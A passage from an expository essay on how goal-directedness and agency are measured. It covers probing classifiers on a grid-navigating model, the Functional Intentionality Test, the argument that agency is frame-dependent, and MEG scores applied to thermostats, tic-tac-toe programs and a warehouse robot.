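Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a weak goal from a weak ability, so they also trained classifiers to read the model's internal activity. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned in words, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. A wrong turn may therefore be a sensible step towards where the model's internal map places the goal.

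Another new test concerns how firmly a system holds a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. Part of it grades purpose. At level 0, where a thermostat presumably belongs, behaviour is purely reactive and the system has no representation of a goal. At level 1, the system can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps a goal within one context or over a short period. The grading covers conversations and sequences of actions, including attempts to talk the system out of its goal. The test is closer to a measure of persistence than to the different-acts criterion, because a system could hold firmly to a goal and have only one way to reach it.

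### Whether the answer depends on the observer

The measures described so far disagree about the thermostat, placing it near the borderline, outside the class, or at the top of the scale. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such disagreements are unavoidable because any measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior choices by the observer. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each involves such a choice.

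1. An agent has a boundary. Someone feeling their way with a stick might or might not include the stick.
2. It is the source of its own acts. Whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues also say.
3. It has a goal. But one can ascribe a goal to anything, even to a rock that "wants" to convince everyone that it is a rock, so the observer needs a principle for setting aside the meaningless ones.
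4. It adapts. If any change of output counts, a thermostat adapts. If only a change in the rule counts, it does not.

The fourth choice explains much of the dispute over thermostats, since the two sides can agree about everything a thermostat does. Nagel looked for a change in output that kept the room warm, while Kenton and colleagues look for a change in the rule that links temperature to output.

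Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. Their examples support the claim that an observer has to choose a frame, but their claim that the choice is arbitrary is harder to accept. They say that even a broken thermostat whose output never changes could be given the goal of setting the room to 20 °C. An observer who assumed that goal would expect the thermostat to respond when somebody opened a window, and it would not. Some frames therefore lead to worse predictions than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be one way to choose between frames.

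### A robot with one efficient route

These measures correct a fault in the 1950 definition by comparing a system against blind choice. That definition counts the blind tic-tac-toe program as purposive and excludes the search program. In the same position, the blind program has a MEG score of 0 for winning and the search program scores 0.41.

Three of the measures make the opposite error with a warehouse robot that plays back a recorded list of 40 moves, which happens to be the only shortest route to a certain shelf. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably classify the robot as an agent, because "go to that shelf" is a much shorter description than the list. The robot would get the highest possible MEG score for reaching the shelf, and it would score 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure because it uses all the ability it has. Yet it has only one act available at each step, and if someone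 moved the shelf, it would drive to the old place. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude it, as Churchman and Ackoff's does.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could calculate MEG after changing a system's surroundings, which would expose the recording. But this would not show how many ways the system has to reach its goal. A robot with one spare route and a robot with ten would both change course if someone blocked the first route, and their scores could be identical until someone blocked the second.
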